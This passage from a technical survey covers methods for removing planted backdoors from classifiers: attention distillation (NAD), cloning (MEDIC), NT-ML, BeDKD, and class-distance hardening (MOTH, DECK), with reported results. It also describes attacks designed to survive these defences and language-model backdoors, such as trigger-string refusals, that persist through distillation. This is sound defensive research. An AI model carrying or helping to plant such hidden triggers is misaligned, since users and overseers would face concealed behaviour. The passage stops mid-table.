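Adversarial training searches for something like the trigger, and the repair can only be as good as what the search finds. Distillation doesn't need this search. It trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs or internal activations of another, the teacher. Engineers normally use it to compress a large model into a small one. It is attractive for repair because a teacher provides thousands of activations to learn from for each image, far more than the single class name a label gives.

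The defender's only well-trained network is the backdoored one, and a student that imitates it may copy the backdoor. In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured this on text classifiers, where the trigger is a word, a sentence or a style of writing. Plain distillation from the backdoored model reduced the average ASR over six attacks only from 95.95% to 92.91%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 66.53%.

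Each method needs a way to keep the backdoor out of the student. The defender can weaken the backdoor in the teacher before distillation, or copy only the parts of the teacher's behaviour that matter for clean images. A defender who still has the poisoned training data can also use it to show the student what not to imitate.

### Neural Attention Distillation

Li and colleagues proposed Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which makes its own teacher out of the backdoored network:

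1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean images for ten epochs. This is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from now on.
2. Take the original, still backdoored network as the student.
3. Run the clean images through both networks and compare their activations at several depths.
4. Train the student to classify the images correctly and to bring its activations closer to the teacher's.

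The comparison uses attention maps, which have nothing to do with the attention layers of language models. At each layer, a convolutional network produces a stack of grids, called channels, and each grid records how strongly one feature responds at each position in the image. NAD collapses the stack into a single grid by squaring the activations and adding them up over the C channels:

A(F) = F₁² + F₂² + … + F_C².

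Squaring gives more weight to strong responses. If ten channels each respond with 1 at some position, the map's value there is 10. If one channel responds with 10 and the others with 0, the value is 100.

NAD then divides each map by its length (the square root of its summed squares) and measures the distance between the results. Suppose the maps have four positions, with (3, 4, 0, 0) for the teacher and (3, 4, 0, 5) for the student. The teacher's map has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The student's has length 7.07 or so and becomes (0.42, 0.57, 0, 0.71). The differences are 0.18, 0.23, 0 and −0.71, and the distance is about 0.77. A student map of (6, 8, 0, 0) would have a distance of zero, because the division removes differences in overall strength and leaves only the pattern.

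The student minimises

cross-entropy + β · (sum of the map distances),

where cross-entropy is the usual classification loss on the clean labels and β sets how much the maps matter. Li and colleagues compared the maps after each of the three groups of layers in their network, a small WideResNet.

Li and colleagues tested NAD on the six attacks from the first section, with 5% clean data. The fine-tuning column shows roughly how clean the teacher was, since they fine-tuned the teacher in almost the same way.

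| Attack | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after NAD | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 17.18% | 4.77% | 85.65% | 81.17% |
| Trojan (patch) | 71.76% | 19.63% | 81.24% | 79.16% |
| Blended | 36.60% | 4.04% | 84.95% | 81.68% |
| Clean-label, with patch | 75.08% | 9.18% | 82.43% | 80.34% |
| SIG (clean-label, waves) | 9.18% | 2.52% | 84.36% | 81.95% |
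| Refool (reflection) | 14.38% | 3.18% | 82.38% | 80.73% |
| Average | 37.36% | 7.22% | 83.50% | 80.83% |

Average ASR started at 99.04%. NAD reduced it much further than fine-tuning did, for about the same loss of accuracy, and brought four of the six backdoors below the strict 5% threshold. Mode connectivity repair, a competing method that looks for a cleaner network along a path in weight space, left average ASR at 25.59%. NAD also reduced the ASR of an all-to-all attack from 79% to 9.7%. When Li and colleagues moved a full-contrast square trigger to the centre of the picture, ASR was 90.77% after fine-tuning and 5.83% after NAD.

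Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack to get these figures, an advantage that a defender who doesn't know the attack would not have. The section "What removal costs in clean accuracy" covers how sensitive the method is to β and how well it worked when other groups ran it.

Li and colleagues also compared NAD with retraining on triggers, using either the attacker's real trigger or one reconstructed by a generative model. Against BadNets, all three repairs left an attack success rate between 3.91% and 4.96%. Against the clean-label attack, retraining left 25.23% with the real trigger and 31.23% with the reconstructed one, while NAD left 9.18%. The weak retraining result probably reflects how Li and colleagues retrained rather than a disadvantage of knowing the trigger, since the idealised defender of the last section also had the real triggers and reached an average of 0.44%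 over ten attacks.

### Which teacher, and for how long

Li and colleagues tried other pairings of teacher and student. The attack success rate fell only slightly when the backdoored network was the teacher and the fine-tuned one was the student, but it fell sharply when both were fine-tuned networks.

A teacher trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean images has never been exposed to the trigger, but it is a poor classifier. On BadNets, teachers of five different designs had accuracies between 61.21% and 64.53%. Their students ended with an ASR between 2.95% and 4.68%, no higher than with a fine-tuned teacher, but their accuracy was between 74.53% and 79.07%, compared with 81.17% with the fine-tuned teacher. The student stays more accurate than its teacher because it also learns from the labels and starts with good features of its own, but it loses some of its original accuracy. Over all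 six attacks, the scratch-trained teacher lowered average ASR by more than 80 percentage points, and it did better than the fine-tuned one against the Trojan attack, which fine-tuning handles badly.

A defender who expects a backdoor that is hard to remove might therefore accept a weaker teacher if it is clean. The teacher could also be any reliable network for the same task, even one with a different architecture, provided its maps are the same size as the student's.

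A fine-tuned teacher still has part of the backdoor, and a student that imitates it for too long picks that part up. Li and colleagues saw this happen when they ran NAD for about 20 epochs against BadNets and the clean-label attack. They suggest stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images has not improved for a few epochs, which in their tests was around the fifth epoch. The defender doesn't need the trigger to follow this rule, but does need to set aside some clean images. The rule also tracks only accuracy, and the point where accuracy levels off may not be where ASR is lowest.

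Repeating the distillation did not help either. After five rounds against BadNets, ASR was no lower than after one, and in some cases about two points higher.

### Why a half-cleaned teacher might help

NAD's students end up much cleaner than their teachers. In the clean-label attack, for example, a fine-tuned network still misclassifies three quarters of the triggered images as the target, while a student trained to imitate such a network misclassifies 9.18%. Neither network receives a triggered image at any point. The units that serve the backdoor hardly respond to clean images in either network, so it isn't obvious why comparing the two should affect the backdoor.

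Li and colleagues give two reasons why distillation helps remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthened its response to ordinary objects, and distillation adds to this effect. The attention map also combines all channels, so they argue that it corrects the backdoor units even when clean images don't activate them.

Their best evidence comes from a version of NAD that compares raw activations channel by channel. It left an ASR of 98.44% against BadNets, far worse than fine-tuning with no teacher, while attention maps left 3.81% in the same test. This is probably because the teacher's and student's activations are almost the same on clean images, so matching them one by one barely changes the student. Attention maps do not always do better, however. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, a method described below, found an average ASR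 of 3.49% with attention maps and 3.30% with raw activations.

The formula for A contradicts the argument about inactive units. The derivative of A with respect to one channel's activation F_i is 2F_i. If an object channel responds with 3 at some position and a backdoor channel with 0.1, the derivatives are 6 and 0.2, so the object channel receives 30 times the correction. A channel at exactly zero receives none. Summing absolute values without squaring them would push both channels equally hard, so the unsquared map should work better if the benefit came from reaching weakly active units. In the test of different maps, however, it left an ASR of 6.89% after five epochs, compared with 4.21% for the squared map.

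(That gap may be noise. Li and colleagues also tried averaging over channels instead of adding, which should make no difference, because dividing by the map's length cancels the factor 1/C. Yet the unsquared average left 12.28%, against 6.89% for the unsquared sum. Only chance or some detail of the code can account for this, and it is a bigger difference than the one between squared and unsquared.)

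The course of training suggests another explanation: at the strengths of β that Li and colleagues used, the map term may move the network's weights far from their starting values, after which the network relearns the clean task from clean images. In the same test, the student's clean accuracy fell from 85.86% to 47.25% in the first epoch, and ASR dropped to 1.36%. In the second epoch, accuracy recovered to 77.91% and ASR rose to 9.81%. By the fifth, accuracy was 81.55% and ASR was 4.21%. This resembles D3, the method in the first section that works by moving the weights as far as possible. With the unsquared maps, accuracy fell less, to between 66% and 69%, and more of the backdoor remained at the end.

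Disruption can't fully explain the results, because the teacher matters too. A backdoored teacher hardly helped a fine-tuned student, although the two networks' maps differ by the same amount whichever one is the teacher. Pairing two fine-tuned networks, however, worked well, and if both were copies of the same network, their maps agreed exactly at the start and the teacher had little to pass on.

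In *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) distilled a backdoored network without a cleaner teacher. They attached small classifiers at several depths and trained these and the network on 5% clean data. Each intermediate section learned to match the deepest section's attention map as well as to predict the labels. Over five attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 97.03% to 4.49% and accuracy from 90.77% to 90.04%. NAD left an average ASR of 49.49% in the same tests. Against one attack that places its trigger over the main object, self-distillation left an ASR of 8.41%, while every other defence tested left at least 88%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra branches provide new units that help the main network unlearn the trigger.

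NAD's success against the original six attacks is better established than the reason for it. If NAD works because the teacher is clean, a defender should put his effort into a better teacher, but if it works by disrupting the student, he could get the same result more directly with a method such as D3. Li and colleagues did not run the experiment that would decide between these explanations, which is to replace the teacher with a backdoored network that differs from the student as much as a clean one would.

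### Cloning into a new network: MEDIC

In NAD, the student starts with the backdoor in its weights, and training has to remove it. Starting from random weights avoids this, but 2,500 labelled images are too few to train such a student well. *MEDIC* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this shortage by training the student to copy the original network's internal activations. Both networks have the same architecture, so each unit in the student corresponds to one in the original, and each image gives the student thousands of values to match, compared with one from a label.

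If the clone copied every activation, it would tend to arrive at the same weights, including those that carry the backdoor. MEDIC therefore weights the units by their importance for each image. The cloning loss is

average over clean images x of Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · [ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢ(x)) / σᵢ ]²,

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i in the original, cᵢ(x) is the activation of the same unit in the clone, and σᵢ is the unit's usual spread, which puts all units on one scale. The defender adds the ordinary classification loss and trains the clone on both.

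MEDIC gives a unit a high weight wᵢ(x) if the unit's activation on this image is far from its average and changing that activation would strongly affect the classification. It scores each condition separately with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The weight is the square root of the product of the two shares.

Consider three invented units and one picture of a cat:

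- Unit A detects fur. It is 3 standard deviations above its average, and its effect on the output is 2.
- Unit B detects the checkerboard. It sits at its average, because the picture has no checkerboard, but its effect on the output is also 2.
- Unit C is 3 standard deviations above its average and has no effect on the output.

Units A, B and C have activation shares of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 and effect shares of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, which give weights of 0.48, 0.11 and 0.18. A setting τ multiplies all the scores before the softmax. At τ = 3 the weights are 0.50, 0.006 and 0.02, so the clone copies the fur detector and is barely constrained on the other two units. At τ = 0 all units have equal weight. Nothing in the clean data then teaches the clone to connect a checkerboard with aeroplanes.

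Because the weights depend on the image, MEDIC doesn't have to classify each unit as good or bad, whereas pruning does. If a unit serves both the backdoor and the ordinary task, MEDIC copies only the unit's behaviour on clean images.

Xu, Tao and colleagues tested nine attacks, seven of them on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data. The other two, Polygon (a coloured shape) and Filter (a photo filter), ran on larger datasets. The last two rows show attacks designed to get past MEDIC. One uses a trigger built from ordinary objects of existing classes, and the other uses a trigger optimised to activate the units that MEDIC copies. The fourth column gives, for each attack, the best result among five rival methods (fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, mode connectivity repair and a second pruning method).

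| Attack | ASR before | Fine-tuning | Best rival | MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, with patch | 100% | 89.2% | 69.9% | 16.8% |
| SIG | 94.5% | 68.3% | 41.9% | 1.5% |
| BadNets | 100% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Reflection | 34.2% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| WaNet (warping) | 96.5% | 13.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Polygon | 99.9% | 60.4% | 19.4% | 13.2% |
| Filter | 100% | 62.0% | 19.5% | 17.8% |
| Trigger of ordinary objects | 79.3% | 37.1% | 9.4% | 7.1% |
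| Trigger optimised against MEDIC | 98.5% | 94.9% | 24.4% | 4.3% |

MEDIC reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to a little over 8% on average and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. No other method came close to these results across all the backdoors. The best of them on average, the second pruning method, lowered ASR by 53.8 points, compared with 79.5 for MEDIC. MEDIC has no advantage where fine-tuning already works, as with BadNets, and three of the nine backdoors still had an ASR above 10% after repair. A repair takes about 15 minutes.

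Without the importance weights, cloning still brought average ASR down to 36%. Starting fresh thus seems to remove more than half of the backdoor by itself, and the weights remove most of the rest. In tests with different values of τ, setting τ to 5 cut ASR by up to 70 points and accuracy by up to 4 points.

Xu, Tao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for copying activations and not just outputs. For a simplified two-layer network, they derive an upper limit on how much worse the clone can be than the original on new images. This limit is never higher for cloning than for ordinary distillation, provided both students match the original's outputs equally well. A smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error, but an experiment also favoured cloning. With only 2% of the training data, cloning kept nearly all of the original's accuracy, while ordinary distillation and training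 from scratch did not.

The MEDIC tests also show why older figures can look better than newer ones. When the attacker trained the backdoored network with data augmentation, the clean-label backdoor became much harder to remove, and the rival methods could hardly reduce it. MEDIC worked with and without augmentation. Since augmentation is routine, defenders should expect to face backdoors trained with it.

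### Methods that also use the poisoned data

Some newer methods assume the defender has the poisoned training set as well as a small clean one. This fits a company that trained its own model on data from the internet and later suspected a backdoor. Someone who received only the finished model can't use these methods.

NT-ML (non-target label training and mutual learning) relies on the fact that when a trigger makes a backdoored network misclassify an image, the correct class usually ranks second. For example, if a checkerboard trigger makes the network classify a cat as an aeroplane, "cat" tends to get the second-highest score. In a BadNets model that Huo and Wolter examined, the correct class was among the top two for more than 80% of triggered images.

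The defender first trains a network normally on the poisoned data, which plants the backdoor. He then trains a second network on the same images, with new labels made from the first network's outputs. For each image, he deletes the probability of the class in the dataset's label and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For example, the first network might classify a cat marked with the checkerboard as 90% aeroplane, 6% cat, 3% dog and 1% frog. The dataset's label is "aeroplane", so deleting that entry and rescaling gives 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% frog. The second network doesn't learn to associate the checkerboard with aeroplanes. For an unmarked cat, the deleted entry is the correct one, but the loss leaves out that class's score, so the network isn't taught that the picture is not a cat.

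This step alone does little to remove the backdoor. The average attack success rate over six attacks on CIFAR-10 fell by 16 points from 94.43%, and most of that drop came from a single clean-label attack, whose success rate fell from 99.97% to 45.89%. The second network is also slightly less accurate than the first.

In the next stage, the two networks teach each other on the clean set, which is 5% of the training data. The second network learns to match the first one's output probabilities, to regain accuracy, and the first learns to match the second one's internal activations, to weaken its own backdoor. Both also learn from the labels. The defender keeps the second network. Fixed roles worked less well in the ablation. Accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both stayed high when the first network was a frozen teacher, and both were low when the second was the teacher.

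On CIFAR-10, the full NT-ML method reduced average ASR to 3.30%, and accuracy fell from 91.12% to 88.02%. On German traffic signs, it reduced average ASR to 3.79%, and accuracy fell from 96.98% to 96.61%. On CIFAR-100, ASR fell from 83.88% to 3.88%, but accuracy fell by more than five points. The highest remaining ASR on CIFAR-10 was 8.96%, for Narcissus, a recent clean-label attack. FT-SAM, the sharpness-aware fine-tuning from the first section, matched NT-ML on five of the six CIFAR-10 attacks but left an ASR of 81.37% on the other.

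NT-ML used the same settings throughout, which is more realistic than choosing a separate β for each attack. But Huo and Wolter chose those settings using a score that combines accuracy and ASR on the same attacks, and a defender cannot compute that score without the trigger.

BeDKD, a method from Wu and colleagues, trains the student to give different outputs from its teacher on poisoned examples, so it first has to find some. It copies the backdoored text classifier and trains the copy on a few clean sentences with deliberately wrong labels, while an extra loss term keeps the copy's internal states close to the original's. The copy becomes much worse at classifying ordinary sentences, but the backdoor still largely works. The method then runs the training data through both networks and compares their outputs. If an ordinary film review scores 95% positive in the original and 10% in the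 copy, the difference is 0.85. If a review with the trigger scores 99% and 97%, the difference is 0.02. Any sentence with a difference below 0.1 is treated as poisoned. On average, this wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean sentences and missed about a fifth of the poisoned ones. The misses do no harm, because BeDKD needs only 32 poisoned sentences.

The student starts as a copy of the backdoored model, and training alternates between two steps. In one, the student learns to imitate the teacher on 320 clean sentences per class. In the other, the sign of the same loss is flipped on the 32 suspicious sentences, which pushes the student away from the teacher's behaviour. Average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95.95% to 1.79% on film reviews, from 97.81% to 1.27% on offensive posts and from 99.19% to 0.81% on news. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and it rose slightly on the first two datasets.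 The method needs the poisoned examples, but adding them to plain distillation without the alternating scheme still left an ASR of 43.28% on film reviews.

Zhang and colleagues use poisoned images too, but discard their labels. After self-distillation has weakened the backdoor, the network labels the images it is confident about and trains on them. This lowered average ASR from 4.49% to 1.89% and raised accuracy from 90.04% to 95.20%, well above that of the original model. When self-distillation was skipped, the network passed its backdoor on through the labels it made, and the blended attack kept an ASR of 99.93%.

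The defender can also restrict which of the teacher's outputs the student learns from. *TMT* (2026) repairs robot policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The teacher is the frozen backdoored policy, and it supplies actions only for scenes without the trigger. The student learns to produce those actions both in these scenes and in matching scenes with the trigger, so it never trains on the teacher's backdoored response. The defender therefore needs scenes that contain the trigger or something close to it.

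### Backdoors that survive distillation

A student trained from new weights on clean data usually doesn't inherit an ordinary image backdoor. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) explains that the attacker's artificial pattern doesn't occur in the clean images, so the student is never trained on the teacher's response to it. But if the attacker ties the backdoor to a pattern that ordinary images already contain, the teacher's outputs on clean data carry the backdoor, and the student can learn it. Inspecting the clean set would not reveal this, because every image in it is genuine.

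Most of the attacks in the tests above were not designed to survive distillation. The exceptions are the square in the centre of the picture, which Li and colleagues designed to get past NAD, and the two attacks that Xu, Tao and colleagues aimed at MEDIC. NAD worked poorly against the two MEDIC attacks, leaving ASRs of 38.0% and 58.5%. Huo and Wolter suggest future research on attackers who know that the defender will use distillation.

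*Inherited or Learned?* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that backdoors in language models can survive distillation and that attackers can design them to do so. The prompts used to distill a language model may contain the trigger, and the student can then learn the backdoor from the data as well as from the teacher. The student may also learn a different version of the backdoor. For example, if the teacher refuses any request that ends in the rare string "tq", the student might refuse only on that string or on any unusual ending. A defender who tests the student only with the original trigger would not notice the difference.

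## Enlarging the distances between classes

Neural Cleanse fails if the smallest pattern it finds isn't the attacker's, or if the attacker's trigger works on only one class of images. The methods in this section measure how large a pattern it takes to make the network classify images from each class as each other class. They then retrain the network until all of these patterns have to be large, so they don't need to identify which one is the attacker's.

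### Measuring the distance from one class to another

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Orthogonalization*, define the distance from class a to class b as the size of the smallest change that makes the network assign images of a to b:

‖a → b‖ = min over T of E‖T(x) − x‖.

Here x is an image of class a, T is a change that flips such images to b, and E is the average over the images. For a fixed patch, the size is the sum of its mask, as in Neural Cleanse. To estimate it, the researchers take 100 images of a and search for a pattern that flips 90% of them to b. They run the search three times from random starting points and keep the smallest pattern.

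The distance between two classes depends on the direction in which it is measured. In an unpoisoned network trained on CIFAR-10, a pattern that turns cars into ships has an average size of 85, while one that turns ships into cars has an average size of 47. Both figures vary by about 4 with the choice of images. The pattern has to supply something the network treats as a sign of the new class, and a smaller sign is apparently enough for cars.

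The measured distance also depends on the search method. For the same network, the Neural Cleanse search gave an average distance of 60.67, while an inversion method that replaces pixels completely instead of blending them gave 166.12. Distances are therefore comparable only if the same method produced them.

### Natural triggers

Class distances can be very short even in unpoisoned networks. In a public ImageNet classifier, Tao and colleagues found a pattern of size 615 that caused over 90% of turtle images to be classified as birds. The size is summed over the three colour channels, so the pattern covers about 205 pixels, roughly the area of a 14×14 square in a 224×224 image. Getting dogs classified as cats took a pattern of size 1,058. By this measure, turtles were closer to birds than dogs were to cats, which suggests that the network had learned to recognise birds partly by some small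 detail that means nothing to a person.

Such a pattern is called a natural trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from the same group at Purdue University, reports 315 natural triggers in 56 normally trained models from the internet, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22×22 pixels made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch shown for comparison has about five times the area. Language classifiers also have natural triggers. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped the classification of 90% of them.

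Tao and colleagues attribute these triggers mainly to the contents of the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that always associates cows with grass, and note that such shortcuts make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one. An attacker with a copy of the model can find and use a natural trigger without poisoning anything.

*Model Orthogonalization* compared natural triggers with planted ones by running the same search on three poisoned ImageNet models and on three class pairs in the unpoisoned one. All six patterns had sizes between 615 and 1,058, and size alone did not separate the two kinds. Fine-tuning on clean images helps little against natural triggers, because they come from clean images.

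### Why longer distances should remove a backdoor

The distance between two classes can't be larger than the size of a planted trigger that turns one class into the other. In the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network, turning cats into aeroplanes takes a pattern of size 59 on average. The checkerboard trigger of the running example does this with nine pixels, or 27 if one counts each colour separately.

The repair uses this argument in reverse. If retraining raises the distance from cat to aeroplane to 100, no pattern smaller than 100, including the checkerboard, can make the network classify most cats as aeroplanes. The defender doesn't need to know what the checkerboard looks like or which classes it connects, as long as retraining increases the distance from every class to every other.

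This argument depends on measuring the distance accurately, though. The search finds a pattern that works but may miss a smaller one. It also looks for patterns that change the classification of 90% of the images, so a trigger that works on only half of them could be smaller than the measured distance. The argument also doesn't cover triggers larger than the new distance.

The images of two classes can be pictured as two clouds of points with a boundary between them. A fixed pattern pushes every point in a cloud by about the same amount in the same direction, so the class distance is roughly the distance from the centre of the cloud to the boundary. If the centres are 10 units apart and the boundary crosses the midpoint of the line between them at a right angle, each centre is 5 units from the boundary. If the boundary is tilted by 45 degrees from that position, the distance falls to 5 ×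 cos 45°, or about 3.5 units. Retraining should therefore turn the boundary until it is orthogonal (perpendicular) to the line between the centres, which explains the word "orthogonalization".

This differs from ordinary adversarial training, which is meant to keep the boundary away from each individual image. Adversarial training also lengthens class distances, but it lowers accuracy much more. In the ImageNet example, the distance from dog to cat was 1,598 in an adversarially trained network and 1,058 in the normal one, but turtles were still closer to birds than dogs were to cats.

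### How MOTH works

MOTH (Model Orthogonalization) starts from a trained network, poisoned or not, and a set of labelled clean images.

1. **Warm-up.** For each class, MOTH searches for one pattern that sends images of all other classes to it. It records how far the loss falls for each source class during the search. A large fall means that the source class started far from the target, which suggests that their distance has room to grow.
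2. **Choosing a pair.** A scheduler picks the two classes, a and b, whose distance seems most likely to grow with more training.
3. **Inversion in both directions.** One search finds a small pattern that turns a into b and another that turns b into a.
4. **Retraining.** MOTH stamps the first pattern on images of a and the second on images of b, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights.
5. **Repeating.** MOTH records how the distances have changed and returns to step 2. It stops when clean accuracy has fallen by an amount that the defender set in advance.

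Unlike Neural Cleanse, MOTH searches for triggers again after each update, so if retraining stops one small trigger from changing the model's classification but leaves another that still does, a later round can find the second.

The scheduler in step 2 is a bandit algorithm. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler with many machines has to divide his coins between those that have paid well and those he hasn't tried enough. Here each "machine" is a pair of classes, and the payoff is growth in distance. In 30% of the rounds MOTH picks a pair at random. In the rest it picks the pair with the highest score,

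(1 − α) · (fall in loss during warm-up) + α · (recent growth in distance),

where α rises from 0 to 1 over the first thousand rounds after the warm-up. Recent growth adds up the percentage changes from each time the pair had its turn, and halves the weight with every step into the past. If a distance went from 40 to 50 and then to 55 (invented figures), the changes are 25% and 10%, and the recent growth is 10% + 25%/2 = 22.5%.

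In one experiment, the distance between the bird and horse classes grew by 65%, from 37 to 61, in 38 rounds and then stopped growing. The distance between deer and horse hardly grew, presumably because the two animals look alike. A scheduler that chooses pairs by how much their distances are growing moves on from both pairs when there is little left to gain.

The searches take most of the computing time, so MOTH starts each one from the last pattern it found for that pair of classes. These old patterns usually still flip 40–60% of the new images, so most of the search can go toward making them smaller.

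### Why MOTH trains both directions together

Suppose the centre of class a lies at 0 on a line, the centre of class b at 10, and the boundary at 5. If the defender trains only against the pattern from a to b, the easiest way to lower the error is to push the boundary towards b, say to 7. The distance from a to b, measured from the centre of a to the boundary, is now 7, but the distance from b to a has dropped to 3. Training next against the pattern from b to a pushes the boundary back.

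Tao and colleagues observed this with aeroplanes and deer. When they trained one direction at a time, the distance from aeroplane to deer shrank between rounds 250 and 400 while the reverse distance kept growing. When they trained both directions together, both distances grew steadily. Moving the boundary towards one class no longer helps in joint training, because it weakens one pattern as much as it strengthens the other. The network has to lower its error in some other way, such as relying on features that a small pattern can't imitate. The search also uses a single loss for both patterns, which discourages it from favouring one side.

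The researchers then removed one component of MOTH at a time, on a ResNet20 network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Average distance | Average gain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 91.52% | 53.49 | – | – |
| Full MOTH | 90.34% | 109.70 | 108.62% | 30 min |
| One direction at a time | 90.69% | 94.16 | 78.90% | 35 min |
| No reuse of old patterns | 90.65% | 103.45 | 95.59% | 45 min |
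| Warm-up on every pair | 90.44% | 105.28 | 99.53% | 52 min |
| No scheduler | 88.78% | 111.09 | 112.84% | 120 min |

Training both directions together has the largest effect on distance. The one-direction version also lost slightly less accuracy, which might explain some of its smaller gain, but the version without reuse kept almost the same accuracy and gained 17 points more.

The scheduler saves time but doesn't make the distances longer, and with many classes it can lengthen them less than training on every pair in turn. On a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes, training on every pair took 28 hours and lengthened the distances by 201.81% on average. MOTH took 74 minutes and lengthened them by 112.34%, at about the same clean accuracy.

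The paper gives MOTH's average gain across all experiments as 177.63% in the abstract but 149.9% in the conclusion. The detailed results support the abstract's figure. MOTH gained 119.87% on nine normally trained networks, 52.87% on nine adversarially trained ones and 232.39% on 30 networks from the US TrojAI programme, which averages 177.63% over all 48. The conclusion also gives the number of network designs as 15, compared with 22 in the abstract, so it may date from an earlier draft.

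These gains are for networks without a planted backdoor. Methods that target planted backdoors hardly change class distances in such networks. Across five such networks, Neural Cleanse increased the distances by an average of 7.60%, and NAD reduced them by an average of 4.59%. A defender who uses either method should expect most natural triggers to remain.

### The test on 59 poisoned models

Tao and colleagues tested whether MOTH removes planted backdoors from 59 poisoned networks, which they picked at random from round 4 of the TrojAI programme, whose final report the first section discusses. The networks classify artificial street signs into 15 to 45 classes. The trigger is a coloured polygon on the sign, between 903 and 6,021 in size, and it works on only one class of signs. They gave every repair method 5% of the original training data.

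MOTH reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to about 1% on average. The best of three other methods (fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse and NAD) left it at 26.75% on average. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on average with every method.

Neural Cleanse did particularly badly, as expected with triggers that work on only one class. It removed 7 of the 59 backdoors and brought another 4 below 25%.

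This test of MOTH is more convincing than many in this field. It covers far more networks than usual, and the US standards agency NIST trained them, so MOTH's developers didn't choose the attack. The developers also tried several settings for each competing defence and kept the best results. But all 59 networks had the same kind of trigger, a fixed patch, which is the kind MOTH assumes.

### What MOTH cannot do

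Some classes are too similar for training to separate them by much. One TrojAI network has two street signs that differ by a single arrow. MOTH raised the distance between them from 1,842 to 3,964, a gain of 115%, but a pattern of that size still covers only about 36×36 pixels out of 224×224. A scanner could not distinguish it by size from a planted backdoor of 4,215. Tao and colleagues suggest that developers publish the distances of a hardened model, so that users know which pairs of classes remain easy to confuse. (Hardening also makes planted backdoors easier to detect, as the section "Checking that the backdoor is gone" explains.)

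The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of classes. Ten classes make 45 pairs, 43 classes make 903, and the 1,283-person face recogniser in the section "Adversarial training against reconstructed triggers" would have 822,403. A scheduler can choose well among a few hundred pairs, but with hundreds of thousands, most would never be chosen. Measuring the result for every pair in one TrojAI network would have taken days, so the researchers measured 100 random pairs.

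MOTH doesn't protect against changes that an attacker computes for one particular image. A ResNet20 network classified none of these tailored images correctly, either before or after hardening. Class distance measures how far the boundary lies from the centre of a class, but individual images can still lie close to the boundary.

MOTH also assumes that the trigger is one fixed pattern, although it had some success against other kinds. Against four networks with reflection triggers, it left an average ASR of 8.98%, compared with 71.43% for NAD. It did less well against composite triggers, which combine ordinary objects from two classes, leaving an ASR between 17.60% and 44.50%. Against photo-filter triggers, it brought the ASR below 3.1% in 23 of 28 networks but left a substantial part of the backdoor in the other five.

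For filter triggers, the researchers also tried a different measure of size. They let the search change the average and spread of each colour over the whole image, and measured how far these moved from their usual values. With this change, MOTH brought 27 of the 28 networks to almost 0% and the last to about 10%. Enlarging class distances therefore seems to work for other triggers if the measure of distance fits them.

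### DECK: distances for triggers that alter the whole image

Counting changed pixels is useless for measuring the size of a trigger such as a warp or a colour filter, because these triggers change nearly every pixel, whether they are subtle or glaring. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares features instead. It runs the original and altered images through an encoder, which is part of a standard ImageNet network, and takes the average squared difference between the two sets of activations. This distance is small when the two images produce similar activations, even if every pixel differs a little.

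The search has to change as well, since no fixed patch can describe a warp. DECK builds the altered image in four steps:

1. Adjust the colours of the image so that each colour channel has a chosen average and spread.
2. Pass the result through the encoder, which turns it into a stack of feature maps.
3. Divide the maps into regions and apply a different small filter to each region.
4. Turn the modified maps back into a picture with a second network, the decoder.

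The search adjusts the colour settings in step 1 and the filters in step 3 until the network under repair assigns the resulting images to the target class. Further loss terms keep each image similar to the original and free of abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The same settings apply to all images but change each one differently, because the filters act on the features it contains. A single filter for the whole image could only change its colour uniformly, so the separate regions matter for triggers such as the "Toaster" photo filter, which turns the middle of an image dark orange and leaves the edges lighter.

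The decoder is the difficult part, because the encoder keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block of its feature maps and the decoder has to fill in the other three. If it always fills them with zeros or copies of the largest value, neighbouring pixels are related in a fixed way, unlike those in real triggers. DECK instead uses random numbers whose spread matches the encoder's usual activations. In a test on CIFAR-10, this increased the average class distance by 52.66%, compared with 36.30% for zeros and 3.52% for copies. The researchers trained the decoder once, on ImageNet, without any backdoor attacks, and it works for every network they repair.

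The rest follows MOTH: DECK chooses a promising pair, generates altered images, adds them with their correct labels to the training batch, and repeats.

### How well DECK removes backdoors

Tao and colleagues tested DECK on 50 poisoned networks with six kinds of attack, using 5% of the training data. DECK reduced the average ASR from 99.06% to 1.94%, while the best of seven other methods reduced it to 14.58%. DECK's average is low largely because 34 of the 50 networks were poisoned with photo filters, and the average ASR on those was 0.55% after repair. On the other 16 networks, DECK reduced the average from 97.16% to 4.90%, compared with 31.68% for MOTH and 31.03% for NAD. It also lowered clean accuracy on these 16 by 1.83 percentage points.

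The table gives some individual results. DFST, the hardest attack, uses a generative network to give pictures the colours of a sunrise. The attacker then retrains the poisoned network against triggers that a scanner has reconstructed, so that fewer units depend on the backdoor.

| Attack and dataset | ASR before | ASR after MOTH | ASR after DECK |
|---|---|---|---|
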